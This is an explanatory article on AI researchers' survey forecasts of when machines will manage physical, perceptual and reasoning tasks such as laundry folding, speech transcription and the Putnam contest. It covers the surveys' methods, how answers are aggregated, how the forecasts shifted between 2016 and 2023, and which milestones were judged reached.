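# Why expert forecasts of AI milestones differ between physical, perceptual and reasoning tasks

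## How researchers are asked to date AI milestones

An AI milestone is a described achievement, such as assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, for which forecasters give a date or a probability. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2009, and the experts' forecasts range from a few years to many decades away, depending on the task. In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry before they succeeded in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students. That order might surprise someone who has watched chatbots improve. To explain a gap like this, it helps to know how much of it reflects beliefs about laundry and mathematics, and how much comes from the questionnaire and the calculations applied to the answers.

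### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. The year given for each survey is the year people answered it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Every survey went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals.

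| Survey | Whose authors received invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, a random half | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | The same six | 2,052, with 1,580 in the analysis | 10% |

The number in the last row drops from 2,052 to 1,580 because the team removed people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

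When five in six of the people contacted do not answer, those who do may hold unusual views. AI Impacts tried to prevent this mainly by revealing little in its invitation, which in 2023 described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that a pilot offered $50 to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand. The group offered money answered at a clearly higher rate, so the team then offered it to everyone. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished.

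The team also looked up public information on people who had not replied. In 2016 it found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2023 it compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found larger differences. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with the dates people gave for human-level AI, but region did. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest, and researchers in Asia answered somewhat less often. AI Impacts therefore infers, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that a perfectly balanced sample would have produced slightly earlier dates.

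These checks can detect differences between respondents and non-respondents, but not an opinion that both groups share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this type may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and comparing one set of AI authors with another would not reveal that. Staff at frontier AI companies are also probably under-represented in the 2024 sample because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues, as Portfolio notes.

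For physical tasks the more awkward omission is roboticists. None of the six venues is a robotics conference. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their sample represented machine learning and not AI as a whole, and they pointed for reassurance to a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which roboticists and other AI experts dated human-level AI only four years apart. That is mild reassurance at best, since two groups can agree about the far end of the road and still disagree about laundry, and the 2017 paper concedes that they might. Widening the pool in 2023 does at least seem to have changed little. Authors from the four added venues and authors from the original two differed by about three weeks in their 50% year for laundry folding, and by under three months for LEGO assembly. (The 50% year is the year by which a forecast gives a milestone an even chance.)

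### What respondents are dating

For individual tasks, the surveys ask when each will become "feasible", meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" within a year of deciding to try. Respondents should ignore whether any lab would choose to. The system doesn't need to be on sale, and for most tasks it doesn't need to be cheap. One expensive robot in a well-funded laboratory could satisfy the laundry question, provided it folded as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee.

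Two broader questions ask about more demanding milestones. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. Full automation of labor, or FAOL, arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. They include cost, which the definition of a feasible task does not, and they cover manual work such as plumbing. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked only about a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

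In each of the first three surveys, the dates for HLMI and FAOL are more than sixty years apart, although the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after respondents have dated the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated.

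### Four tasks each

AI Impacts assigned each respondent four of the 39 tasks in its 2023 questionnaire, which produced around 250 estimates per task. The 2016 survey had a smaller sample and 32 tasks, and some milestones had as few as 24 respondents, so small changes in a task's forecast date since then deserve little weight.

This design also limits what a ranking of tasks can mean. If each respondent's four tasks were a simple random draw, only about 22 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 would have dated both laundry folding and the Putnam. Comparing the two tasks therefore means comparing the answers of two largely separate groups. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, since the groups should differ in optimism only by chance, but it does not establish that a typical researcher asked both questions together would date laundry folding earlier.

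For each task, half the respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task is feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible within fixed numbers of years, which in 2023 were usually 10, 20 and 50. The published dates combine both groups, although the second group's answers imply systematically later dates.

### From three pairs to one date

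Three points do not make a forecast for every year, so the analysts fill in the rest. They do it in three steps.

The analysts first fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, to each person's answers. The probability starts at zero today, climbs, and levels off towards one, with a longer stretch on the late side than on the early side. A shape *k* and a scale *θ*, the latter measured in years, determine the curve. If F(t) is the probability that the milestone has become feasible within *t* years, the analysts choose *k* and *θ* to minimise the sum of the squared gaps, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))², where the *p*s and *t*s are the respondent's three pairs of probabilities and years.

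Next they average the respondents' curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. Finally they find the year at which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which is the date that appears in the headlines.

Two invented respondents show what the averaging does. An optimist gives a task a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. A sceptic gives the same probabilities at ten times the distance: 30, 100 and 230 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 6 years comes within about one percentage point of all three of the optimist's answers, and the formula for that shape is short:

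F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/6) × e^(−t/6)

Replacing 6 with 60 gives the sceptic's curve.

| Years from now | Optimist | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 26 | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 180 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% in 26 years, when the optimist thinks the task will almost certainly be feasible and the sceptic thinks it almost certainly will not. After about year 50 the optimist's curve has stopped rising, so the average rises only half as fast as the sceptic's curve and doesn't reach 90% until year 180. This long tail would appear even if both respondents were quite sure of their own dates, because the average mixes each person's doubt with the disagreement between them. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell the two apart.

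Some respondents stretch the tail further by writing "never", which the analysts of the 2023 data entered as 100 million years. These answers add nothing to the average probability in any year that matters, so if a fifth of the sample gave them, the combined curve could not pass 80%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much such choices matter. He criticised the fitting step because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points, and because squared differences are a poor measure of fit for probabilities near 0% or 100%. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined results barely changed, however, when he used flexible curves that match every answer exactly.

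The averaging step matters much more. For FAOL, Adamczewski found that one cluster of respondents gave a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gave a probability near one. Averaged in the usual way, the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843. He prefers to take the median respondent's probability in each year. If a second optimist is added to the invented example, the median curve matches the optimists' curve and reaches 90% in year 23, while the average reaches it in about year 146. But the median ignores how far the sceptic's answer is from the others, and Adamczewski rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He saw the same pattern for the four occupations, which include truck driver and surgeon. The median curve gives later dates than the average for lower probabilities and earlier dates for higher ones. The late end of any of these forecasts therefore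 depends partly on the method, and the 50% year is safest to read alongside the spread of answers.

### Physical, perceptual and reasoning tasks

Readers, not the questionnaire, group the tasks by kind, based on what a machine must do to succeed at each one.

A physical task, such as folding laundry, requires moving or handling things in the world. A perceptual task consists of recognising, transcribing or reconstructing what is seen or heard, without acting on it. The survey's clearest example is transcribing speech in varied accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical person can. A reasoning task involves working with symbols, whether in mathematics, code, prose or planning research. One example is performing as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition.

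Only four of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list need a robot: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a five-kilometre city race on two legs and wiring a new house. Any general claim about when AI researchers expect machines to acquire physical skills rests on those four task descriptions and the physical parts of truck driving, shop work and surgery.

Surgery combines perceptual, reasoning and physical tasks. A surgeon reads scans, decides what to cut and then cuts it, so a forecast for the whole occupation does not show which part the respondent thought would hold machines back. Experimental science is also mixed, since a chemist who reasons out an experiment must still run it. Such forecasts are still useful, because the date for an occupation that needs all three kinds of skill depends on the one machines acquire last.

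### LEAP and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) supplements the surveys. It asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public specific, quantifiable questions and scores their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Some LEAP questions cannot be settled by an outside fact, and panellists instead predict what the panel itself will later say. A reported 23% can therefore be an expected share of panellists rather than the chance of an event. The institute corrected its report on this point, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records.

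Metaculus is an online platform where forecasters can revise their answers to standing questions as news arrives. Its best-known AI question asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. In 2020 the median answer was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). In 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. A survey repeated every few years would have recorded this change only in steps.

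## What researchers predicted for physical, perceptual and reasoning tasks

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Of the six tasks they expected to take longer, five involve mathematics or research and one, wiring a new house, is physical. They predicted earlier dates for LEGO assembly and laundry folding than for the Putnam contest.

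The table compares these forecasts with those of 2016. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the number of years until each of the six latest tasks. For the other tasks, "by 2033" means only that the 50% year falls within ten years of the survey. The last column shows each task's position in a chart of the 2023 results. The chart appears to run from earliest to latest, since all eight milestones with stated dates follow that order.

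| Kind | Milestone | 50% year, 2016 survey | 50% year, 2023 survey | Place among 39 tasks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Fold laundry | 2022 | by 2033 | 24 |
| | Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | by 2033 | 29 |
| | Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 2028 | by 2033 | 31 |
| | Wire a new house | not asked | 2040 | 36 |
| Perceptual | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | by 2033 | 7 |
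| | Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | by 2033 | 19 |
| | Recognise an object after seeing one image | 2025 | by 2033 | 21 |
| Reasoning | Write best-selling fiction | 2049 | by 2033 | 26 |
| | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | by 2033 | 30 |
| | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 | 34 |
| | Replicate a machine-learning paper | not asked | 2035 | 35 |
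| | Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | not asked | 2042 | 37 |
| | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | 38 |
| | Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 | 39 |
| Occupation | Truck driver | 2027 | about 2035 | – |
| | Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | – |
| | AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | later than surgeon | – |

The 2023 entries for occupations are inferences. The entry for truck driver is based on its position in the chart, between two tasks dated 2035. Surgeon comes after the unsolved mathematics problem, and Grace and colleagues report that its date was later than in the 2016 survey, which puts it past 2053. Their paper shows the 2022 task dates only as points on a chart, so this section uses the 2022 survey only to describe changes between it and the 2023 survey. The comparison of tasks ends with 2023 because press coverage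 of the 2024 survey gives dates for HLMI and FAOL but not for individual tasks.

### Where the physical tasks fall

Three of the four robot tasks are in the group of 33, all among its last ten. Speech transcription, the new-angle video and one-shot recognition come earlier. So respondents in 2023 expected machines to see and hear well before they could handle clothes and plastic bricks, but they did not expect machines to do mathematics before they could do either of these.

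The makeup of the six late tasks depends a good deal on which tasks the survey asked about. AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, and four of them are among the six: house wiring, the two machine-learning papers and the unsolved mathematics problem. Respondents expected only two of the 32 older tasks to be more than ten years away, and both are reasoning tasks. If AI Impacts had added plumbing and roofing instead of the two kinds of research paper, physical tasks would make up much more of the late group.

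Most of the tasks with late predicted dates are also whole projects. To wire a house, a machine gets a one-sentence instruction and the information an electrician would have, and must finish the job with no further help. The machine-learning study starts with a one-sentence research question and requires a paper good enough for a leading conference. Folding a shirt and sitting an exam are short tasks by comparison. The distinction between projects and short tasks fits the predicted dates at least as well as the one between physical and mental tasks, though not perfectly. Building a payment website from scratch is also a project, but respondents gave AI an even chance of doing it by 2028.

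The forecasts for occupations don't group by type of task either. Driving a truck and operating on a patient both need a machine that acts in the world, yet their predicted dates are almost two decades or more apart, and AI research, which people do at a desk, comes after both. The order was the same in 2016, and Grace and colleagues found it among respondents with first degrees from Europe, from North America and from Asia. Across these three groups, the forecasts were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers, 31 to 46 for surgeons and 80 to 124 for AI researchers.

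For the two broadest milestones, all three surveys have stated 50% years:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These forecasts cannot be placed on the same timeline as the task forecasts. HLMI requires machines to do every task, but the date forecast for it in 2023 is three years before the date for the unsolved mathematics problem and at least six years before the date for the surgeon. One person could not consistently give all these dates, but they come from different groups who answered differently worded questions.

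### How the order has changed since 2016

The 2016 forecasts followed a much clearer pattern. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be achieved within ten years and three much later than the rest: publishable theorems in 43 years, the Putnam in 34 and best-selling fiction in 33. The next furthest task, at 18 years, was beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Respondents expected laundry folding in under six years, two years before speech transcription. Researchers at that time seem to have regarded housework as a near-term engineering problem and expected outstanding intellectual work around the middle of the century.

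By 2023, researchers expected AI to reach the fiction and Putnam milestones within ten years, as they already did for laundry. The gap between laundry and the Putnam had shrunk from 28 years in 2016 to less than ten, because the laundry forecast had moved later and the Putnam forecast earlier. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 dates and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The three must be theorems, the Putnam and fiction, whose dates each moved at least 14 years earlier. The 15 that moved later included every physical task in the comparison.

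Some of that slippage comes from the method. AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks on the list whether or not a machine had already done them, and because the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, no task can receive a date in the past. Laundry folding had a 50% year of 2022 in the first survey, so in 2023 its date could only move later, even if respondents thought a laboratory could already do it. The same is true of several games. LEGO assembly and the 5 km race are better evidence of a real change in opinion, since the dates predicted for them in 2016 were still in the future when people answered in 2023. But those earlier dates are uncertain, because only 35 people gave one for LEGO assembly and 28 for the race.

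### The 2019 survey

Between the first two AI Impacts surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They analysed forecasts from 296 researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and collected most of these forecasts in autumn 2019. Each respondent predicted dates for three milestones, which gave an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone.

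The team asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas AI Impacts asks when it will be feasible. The first condition is harder to satisfy, because someone must choose to do the task and then announce it. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys were earlier than in 2016, even though the stricter wording should have made them later. The largest changes were in reasoning, where the forecast date became earlier by 29 years for the Putnam, 25 for best-selling fiction and 12 for publishable theorems.

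Zhang and colleagues also published the spread of individual answers from the half of the sample that estimated when each milestone would reach fixed probabilities. The figures below are the number of years, counted from 2019, until respondents thought a milestone would have a 50% chance of having been reached.

| Milestone | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
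| Assemble an IKEA chair faster than a person | 5.5 | 4.8 to 8 | 20 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 9 | 4 to 10 | 17 |
| Fold laundry | 10 | 3 to 10 | 19 |
| Drive better than the median person | 10 | 5 to 18.8 | 18 |
| Transcribe speech | 5 | 3.5 to 7.5 | 19 |
| Recognise an object after one image | 10 | 5 to 20 | 19 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 12.5 | 8.5 to 50 | 22 |
| Write best-selling fiction | 15 | 10 to 20 | 17 |
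| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 20 | 10 to 50 | 20 |

The median answers for laundry and the Putnam are only two and a half years apart, but respondents disagreed much more about the Putnam. No one gave laundry more than 15 years, while a quarter of the Putnam group answered 50 years or more and one person answered 400. The mean is therefore 49 years for the Putnam and 7 for laundry, and any method that gives weight to distant answers will show a wide gap between the two tasks. The narrow range for laundry does not extend to all physical tasks, since one of the 17 people who gave a forecast for LEGO assembly said 100 years.

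With groups this small, one extreme answer can distort the mean. One of the 20 respondents on theorem proving said it would take 60,000 years for the chance of reaching the milestone to hit 90%, which raised the group's mean to more than 3,000 years. Zhang's team mostly avoided this problem by building its combined forecasts from medians, and it reworked the 2016 data in the same way before comparing the two surveys.

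It is also unclear how much opinion changed between 2016 and 2019. The team tested each milestone in two ways, and the difference was significant for three milestones, including the Putnam, under one test and for none under the other. Some questions had also changed. The 2016 LEGO task required non-specialised robot hardware, while the 2019 version allowed specialised hardware, which is easier, so the earlier date forecast for it is weak evidence of greater confidence in robots. In 2019, respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed years were given horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years, much shorter than those used in 2016, and the range offered may influence people's answers.

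The most serious doubt about the shift to earlier dates between the surveys is that it may be due as much to who answered as to anyone changing their mind. Zhang and colleagues obtained new milestone forecasts from 41 of the 2016 respondents, who did not give earlier dates than before. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the predicted waits in 2019 were if anything longer, possibly because the wording was stricter. The earlier dates came from newly contacted researchers.

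In the 2019 data, respondents who expected human-level AI early were no more likely than others to expect the milestones early. This suggests that the task forecasts don't merely reflect how optimistic a person is about AI.

### What moved between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey ran from June to early August, and the 2023 survey ran in October. Between the two, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both and later for the other 11. On average, it moved one year earlier.

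Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to see which of these changes were larger than chance would produce. The test discards the highest and lowest answers before comparing two averages, and they applied it only to respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. The table shows how much sooner the 2023 respondents expected a 50% chance of each milestone being reached, with a minus sign meaning later.

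| Milestone | Years sooner in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Best-selling fiction | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| 5 km race | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Putnam | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Speech transcription | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| One-shot recognition | 1.2 | −2.3 to 4.7 |
| Laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
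| Publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| LEGO | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

These figures seem to measure waiting times, since respondents gave a number of years from the day they answered. If so, a forecast of 2035 in both surveys would appear in the table as a little over a year sooner, because that much time passed between them. On that reading, the calendar date for laundry barely changed, and the dates for LEGO assembly and the truck driver moved later by more than a year.

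ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation for the larger changes, because OpenAI released it between the two surveys. If it had changed only what researchers thought about language, their forecasts for writing and question answering should have moved earlier, and their forecasts for robot tasks should not have changed. Some results fit this pattern. The forecast for writing fiction moved six years earlier, the one for answering factual questions that have no settled answer moved five years earlier, and the one for answering open-ended questions using the web moved about two years earlier. Forecasts for laundry, LEGO assembly and truck driving show no significant change.

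Progress in language models does not easily explain other results. Language models have no obvious use for a robot running a 5 km race through city streets, but the forecast date for that task moved forward by more than the date for speech transcription. The dates for surgery and shop work did too. The date for the high-school history essay, one of the listed tasks closest to what ChatGPT does, moved by only 1.2 years, with an interval that includes zero. Respondents already thought the essay was close, so its date had little room to fall. For the race, the most likely link to ChatGPT is indirect, in that a year of striking news may have made researchers more hopeful about AI in general. The 13-year fall in the HLMI date is consistent with that, but two surveys fourteen months apart are not enough to separate a general change of mood from new beliefs about particular tasks.

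The release of ChatGPT also cannot explain the earlier rise of the Putnam and of fiction. If the 2019 results are roughly right, most of that rise had already happened three years before the release.

The interval for the change in the laundry forecast runs from almost five years sooner to more than three years later, which includes the 2.7-year change for speech transcription. The survey therefore does not show that researchers changed their forecasts for speech transcription but not for laundry. For theorem proving, the interval extends more than seven years in both directions, so it gives almost no information about how that forecast changed.

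Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed significantly at the usual 5% level, all towards earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 32 tests, so some forecasts probably did change. But no single task's change would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so the result for the 5 km race in particular is weak evidence.

### The last job to be automated

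Grace and colleagues used the job categories of O*NET, a database of American occupations, to sort the jobs that respondents in 2023 named as likely to be among the last automated:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

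No building or repair trade was in the top five. Healthcare is the only one of the five categories where skilled handwork is central to many jobs, and those jobs also require diagnosis and dealing with patients.

An unkind reading is that experts think their own work is the hardest to replace. Computing comes first in the list, and of the four occupations that everyone in this part of the survey gave a date for, AI researcher came last, after surgeon. On this reading, people see the difficult parts of their own jobs but miss them in other people's, so AI researchers underestimate how hard it is to replace an electrician.

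The task forecasts only partly support that reading. Respondents gave machines an even chance of fine-tuning a language model unaided by 2028, which is ordinary work in their field, so they did not treat all of their own work as safe. They also dated a publishable machine-learning paper to 2042, three years before publishable mathematics and eight before the unsolved mathematics problem. If they were flattering themselves, one would expect their own papers to come last. They appear to think original research is hard in any field, and the 77 answers naming jobs in the sciences also suggest this.

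Respondents named the last occupation they expected to be automated just after estimating a date for AI researcher, and this order may also have influenced their answers. It is also reasonable to expect AI research to be among the last jobs automated, because someone has to work out how to automate whatever work remains. But one could as easily argue the opposite, since machines that can do AI research might quickly automate everything else.

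Respondents do not hold this view very firmly. The forecast for the AI researcher occupation moved by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023, far more than for any of the other three. Among respondents asked to give years for fixed probabilities, about one in ten left this question blank, more than for any other question in the survey. The sample also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI researchers are favouring their own profession. Testing that would mean asking surgeons and electricians the same questions and seeing which job each group puts last.

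## Which predicted milestones have been reached

By early 2023, AI systems had done about a third of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, according to two people who graded the whole list around that time. Patrick Levermore counted ten in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). The blogger Scott Alexander counted eleven in one table of *Through a Glass Darkly* and nine in another, and none of the tasks he counted needed a robot.

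Both gradings predate the Beijing humanoid half-marathons of 2025 and 2026, the December 2025 Putnam contest and OpenAI's 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. Milestones graded "not met" as of early 2023 may have been met since.

### Twelve milestones and their wording

For nine of the twelve tasks, the dates in this table are the median answers that Alexander reports. They differ somewhat from the 50% years given earlier, which come from averaged curves. The other three tasks first appeared in the October 2023 survey, after both gradings, so the table gives their 50% years from that survey.

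| Kind | What a machine must do | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Verdict, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not met |
| | Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
| | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Not met |
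| | Wire a new house | – | – | Ungraded (2023 forecast: 2040) |
| Perceptual | Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed |
| | Recognise an object in varied settings after one labelled image | 2024 | 2027 | Not met |
| | Make a realistic video of a filmed scene from a very different angle | 2026 | 2027 | Disputed |
| | Read text aloud so that an expert listener takes it for a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not met |
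| Reasoning | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Not met |
| | Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not met |
| | Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | – | – | Ungraded (2023 forecast: 2050) |
| | Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | – | – | Ungraded (2023 forecast: by 2033) |

Seven of the nine median forecasts from 2022 are exactly five years away, and the other two are ten and fifteen years away. People evidently answer in round numbers. Laundry, LEGO and the Putnam therefore have the same median date in the 2022 forecasts, and they can be ranked only by the spread of answers around it.

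**Physical tasks.** Alexander describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", a higher standard than the survey set. This probably didn't affect the verdict that the milestone was unmet, because Levermore also treated it as unmet. A company's video of a robot folding shirts would not be enough to change that verdict. Someone would have to time the robot against shop staff, using clothes the company had not picked, and confirm that no person was controlling it.

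Of the survey's four robot tasks, only house wiring specifies that the machine must work "without more input from humans". The other three appear under a question about "AI tasks", so a sensible reading excludes teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. But the wording doesn't rule it out, so a company could argue that a teleoperated robot had reached one of these milestones.

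The LEGO task is difficult because the robot must be able to build any set. A robot that has built ten sets may still fail on another with smaller parts or a more awkward order of assembly. For context, Grace and colleagues told respondents about a 2016 system that could join single large LEGO pieces, which is far short of following an instruction booklet.

A half-marathon result is only indirect evidence for the 5 km race milestone. A robot could beat the fastest people over a half-marathon and still lose to them over 5 km, because they run the shorter distance at a quicker pace. A win against other robots or amateur runners would not count at all.

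**Perceptual tasks.** Whether speech transcription counts as met can depend heavily on the milestone's wording. Levermore counted it as met because OpenAI had reported that its Whisper system came close to professional transcribers on English speech, and the survey requires only the level of a typical person. In the discussion under Levermore's revised post, one commenter wanted to count it as unmet, believing that a machine had to equal the best transcribers. Another commenter tested Whisper himself. On clear speech it correctly wrote "Hyderabad" where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and", but on a noisy recording with varied accents he thought it did worse than a typical person would. Because the milestone is about noise and accents, he would also have marked it as unmet, though close.

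In Alexander's article, the table for the 2016 forecasts lists transcription as reached in 2022 and the new-angle video as reached in 2021, but the table for the 2022 forecasts lists both as unmet.

The voice-actor task has a similar problem. *Atari early*, a survey team member's informal check on a few of the forecasts, reports that machine reading seemed to be coming along "to my very non-expert ear". The survey's standard is an expert's ear, so a voice that fools most people could still fail.

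**Reasoning tasks.** By 2023, AI had clearly not achieved either of the two mathematics tasks on the 2016 list. The Putnam is the easier of the two to grade because the contest has set problems, known solutions and human scores. A new contest is better evidence than an old one, since the old problems may be in a system's training data. The survey doesn't specify whether the machine must work within the students' time limit.

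The theorem milestone requires a machine to produce publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", so a single published proof would not satisfy it. The machine has to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

To reach the unsolved-problem milestone, a machine must solve just one problem from a list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. One Millennium problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, so OpenAI's claim is directly relevant. To decide whether the milestone has been reached, mathematicians would need to establish that the proof is correct, that it answers the problem as stated, and that people did not supply important steps.

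The security task requires the machine both to find a flaw in a project with more than 100,000 users and to repair it, starting from a one-sentence description.

### The size and direction of the errors

Alexander's first table allows a rough comparison by kind of task for the whole 2016 list. The last column compares the year he judged a task reached with the median forecast.

| Kind | Tasks | Reached by early 2023 | Average error for the tasks reached |
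|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 3 | 0 | – |
| Perceptual | 5 | 3 | 2.8 years sooner than forecast |
| Everything else, including text, code, mathematics and games | 24 | 8 | 1.9 years sooner than forecast |

The laundry milestone was about a year and a half overdue by then. The other two robot tasks were forecast for 2026, so it was too early to tell whether those forecasts were wrong.

The averages in the last column include only tasks reached by early 2023, so they are not a fair test of whether researchers were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about everything else. A task forecast for 2026, for example, could be included only if it arrived early. The perceptual average also depends on whether transcription and the new-angle video count as reached. Alexander's second table counts both as unmet, which leaves only grouping images of unfamiliar objects, a task that arrived half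 a year later than forecast.

A fairer test includes only the eleven tasks whose median date was 2023 or earlier. Machines had done five of them: grouping images, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, writing a school history essay and playing championship poker. The six they had not done were translation, telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, a set of Atari games and laundry. A task is supposed to have an even chance of being done by its median date, so five out of eleven is about what good forecasts would produce.

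Laundry is the only physical task among the eleven, so one miss is very weak evidence that researchers expect too much of robots. For the reasoning tasks forecast for the 2050s and 2060s, events by 2023 could only have shown that a forecast was too late, because the predicted dates were still decades away.

### Levermore's score

Levermore used the respondents' probabilities as well as their median dates. For each task, he looked up the median respondent's probability that it would be feasible five and a half years after the 2016 survey. These probabilities add up to about nine tasks, compared with the ten he counted as reached. His count was uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

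He then calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the task was reached and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every task takes two-thirds as long | 0.29 |
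| The same forecasts shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The first three figures are from Levermore's revised post. The figure for the shuffled forecasts is from his original version, in which the respondents scored 0.19. The shuffled forecasts did worst, which suggests that respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first. But he shuffled them only once, and another shuffle might have scored better or worse.

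His method was also somewhat harsh on the respondents. If someone gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore used 10% for the point five and a half years out, although a smooth curve would have given a higher probability.

With 32 tasks, one verdict can noticeably change the overall score. A task with a forecast of 10% adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it was not reached, and 0.81 if it was. Changing that verdict therefore moves the overall score by 0.025, more than half the distance between the respondents' score and that of a person who always answers 50%.

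Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. The conclusion about robotics is based on a single task, laundry, while several tasks support the one about text and code.

### Disagreements between graders

Levermore counted a task as reached if someone had publicly done it. He acknowledged that this was stricter than the question, which asked what was feasible for a laboratory. Outsiders can see only what laboratories have done and announced.

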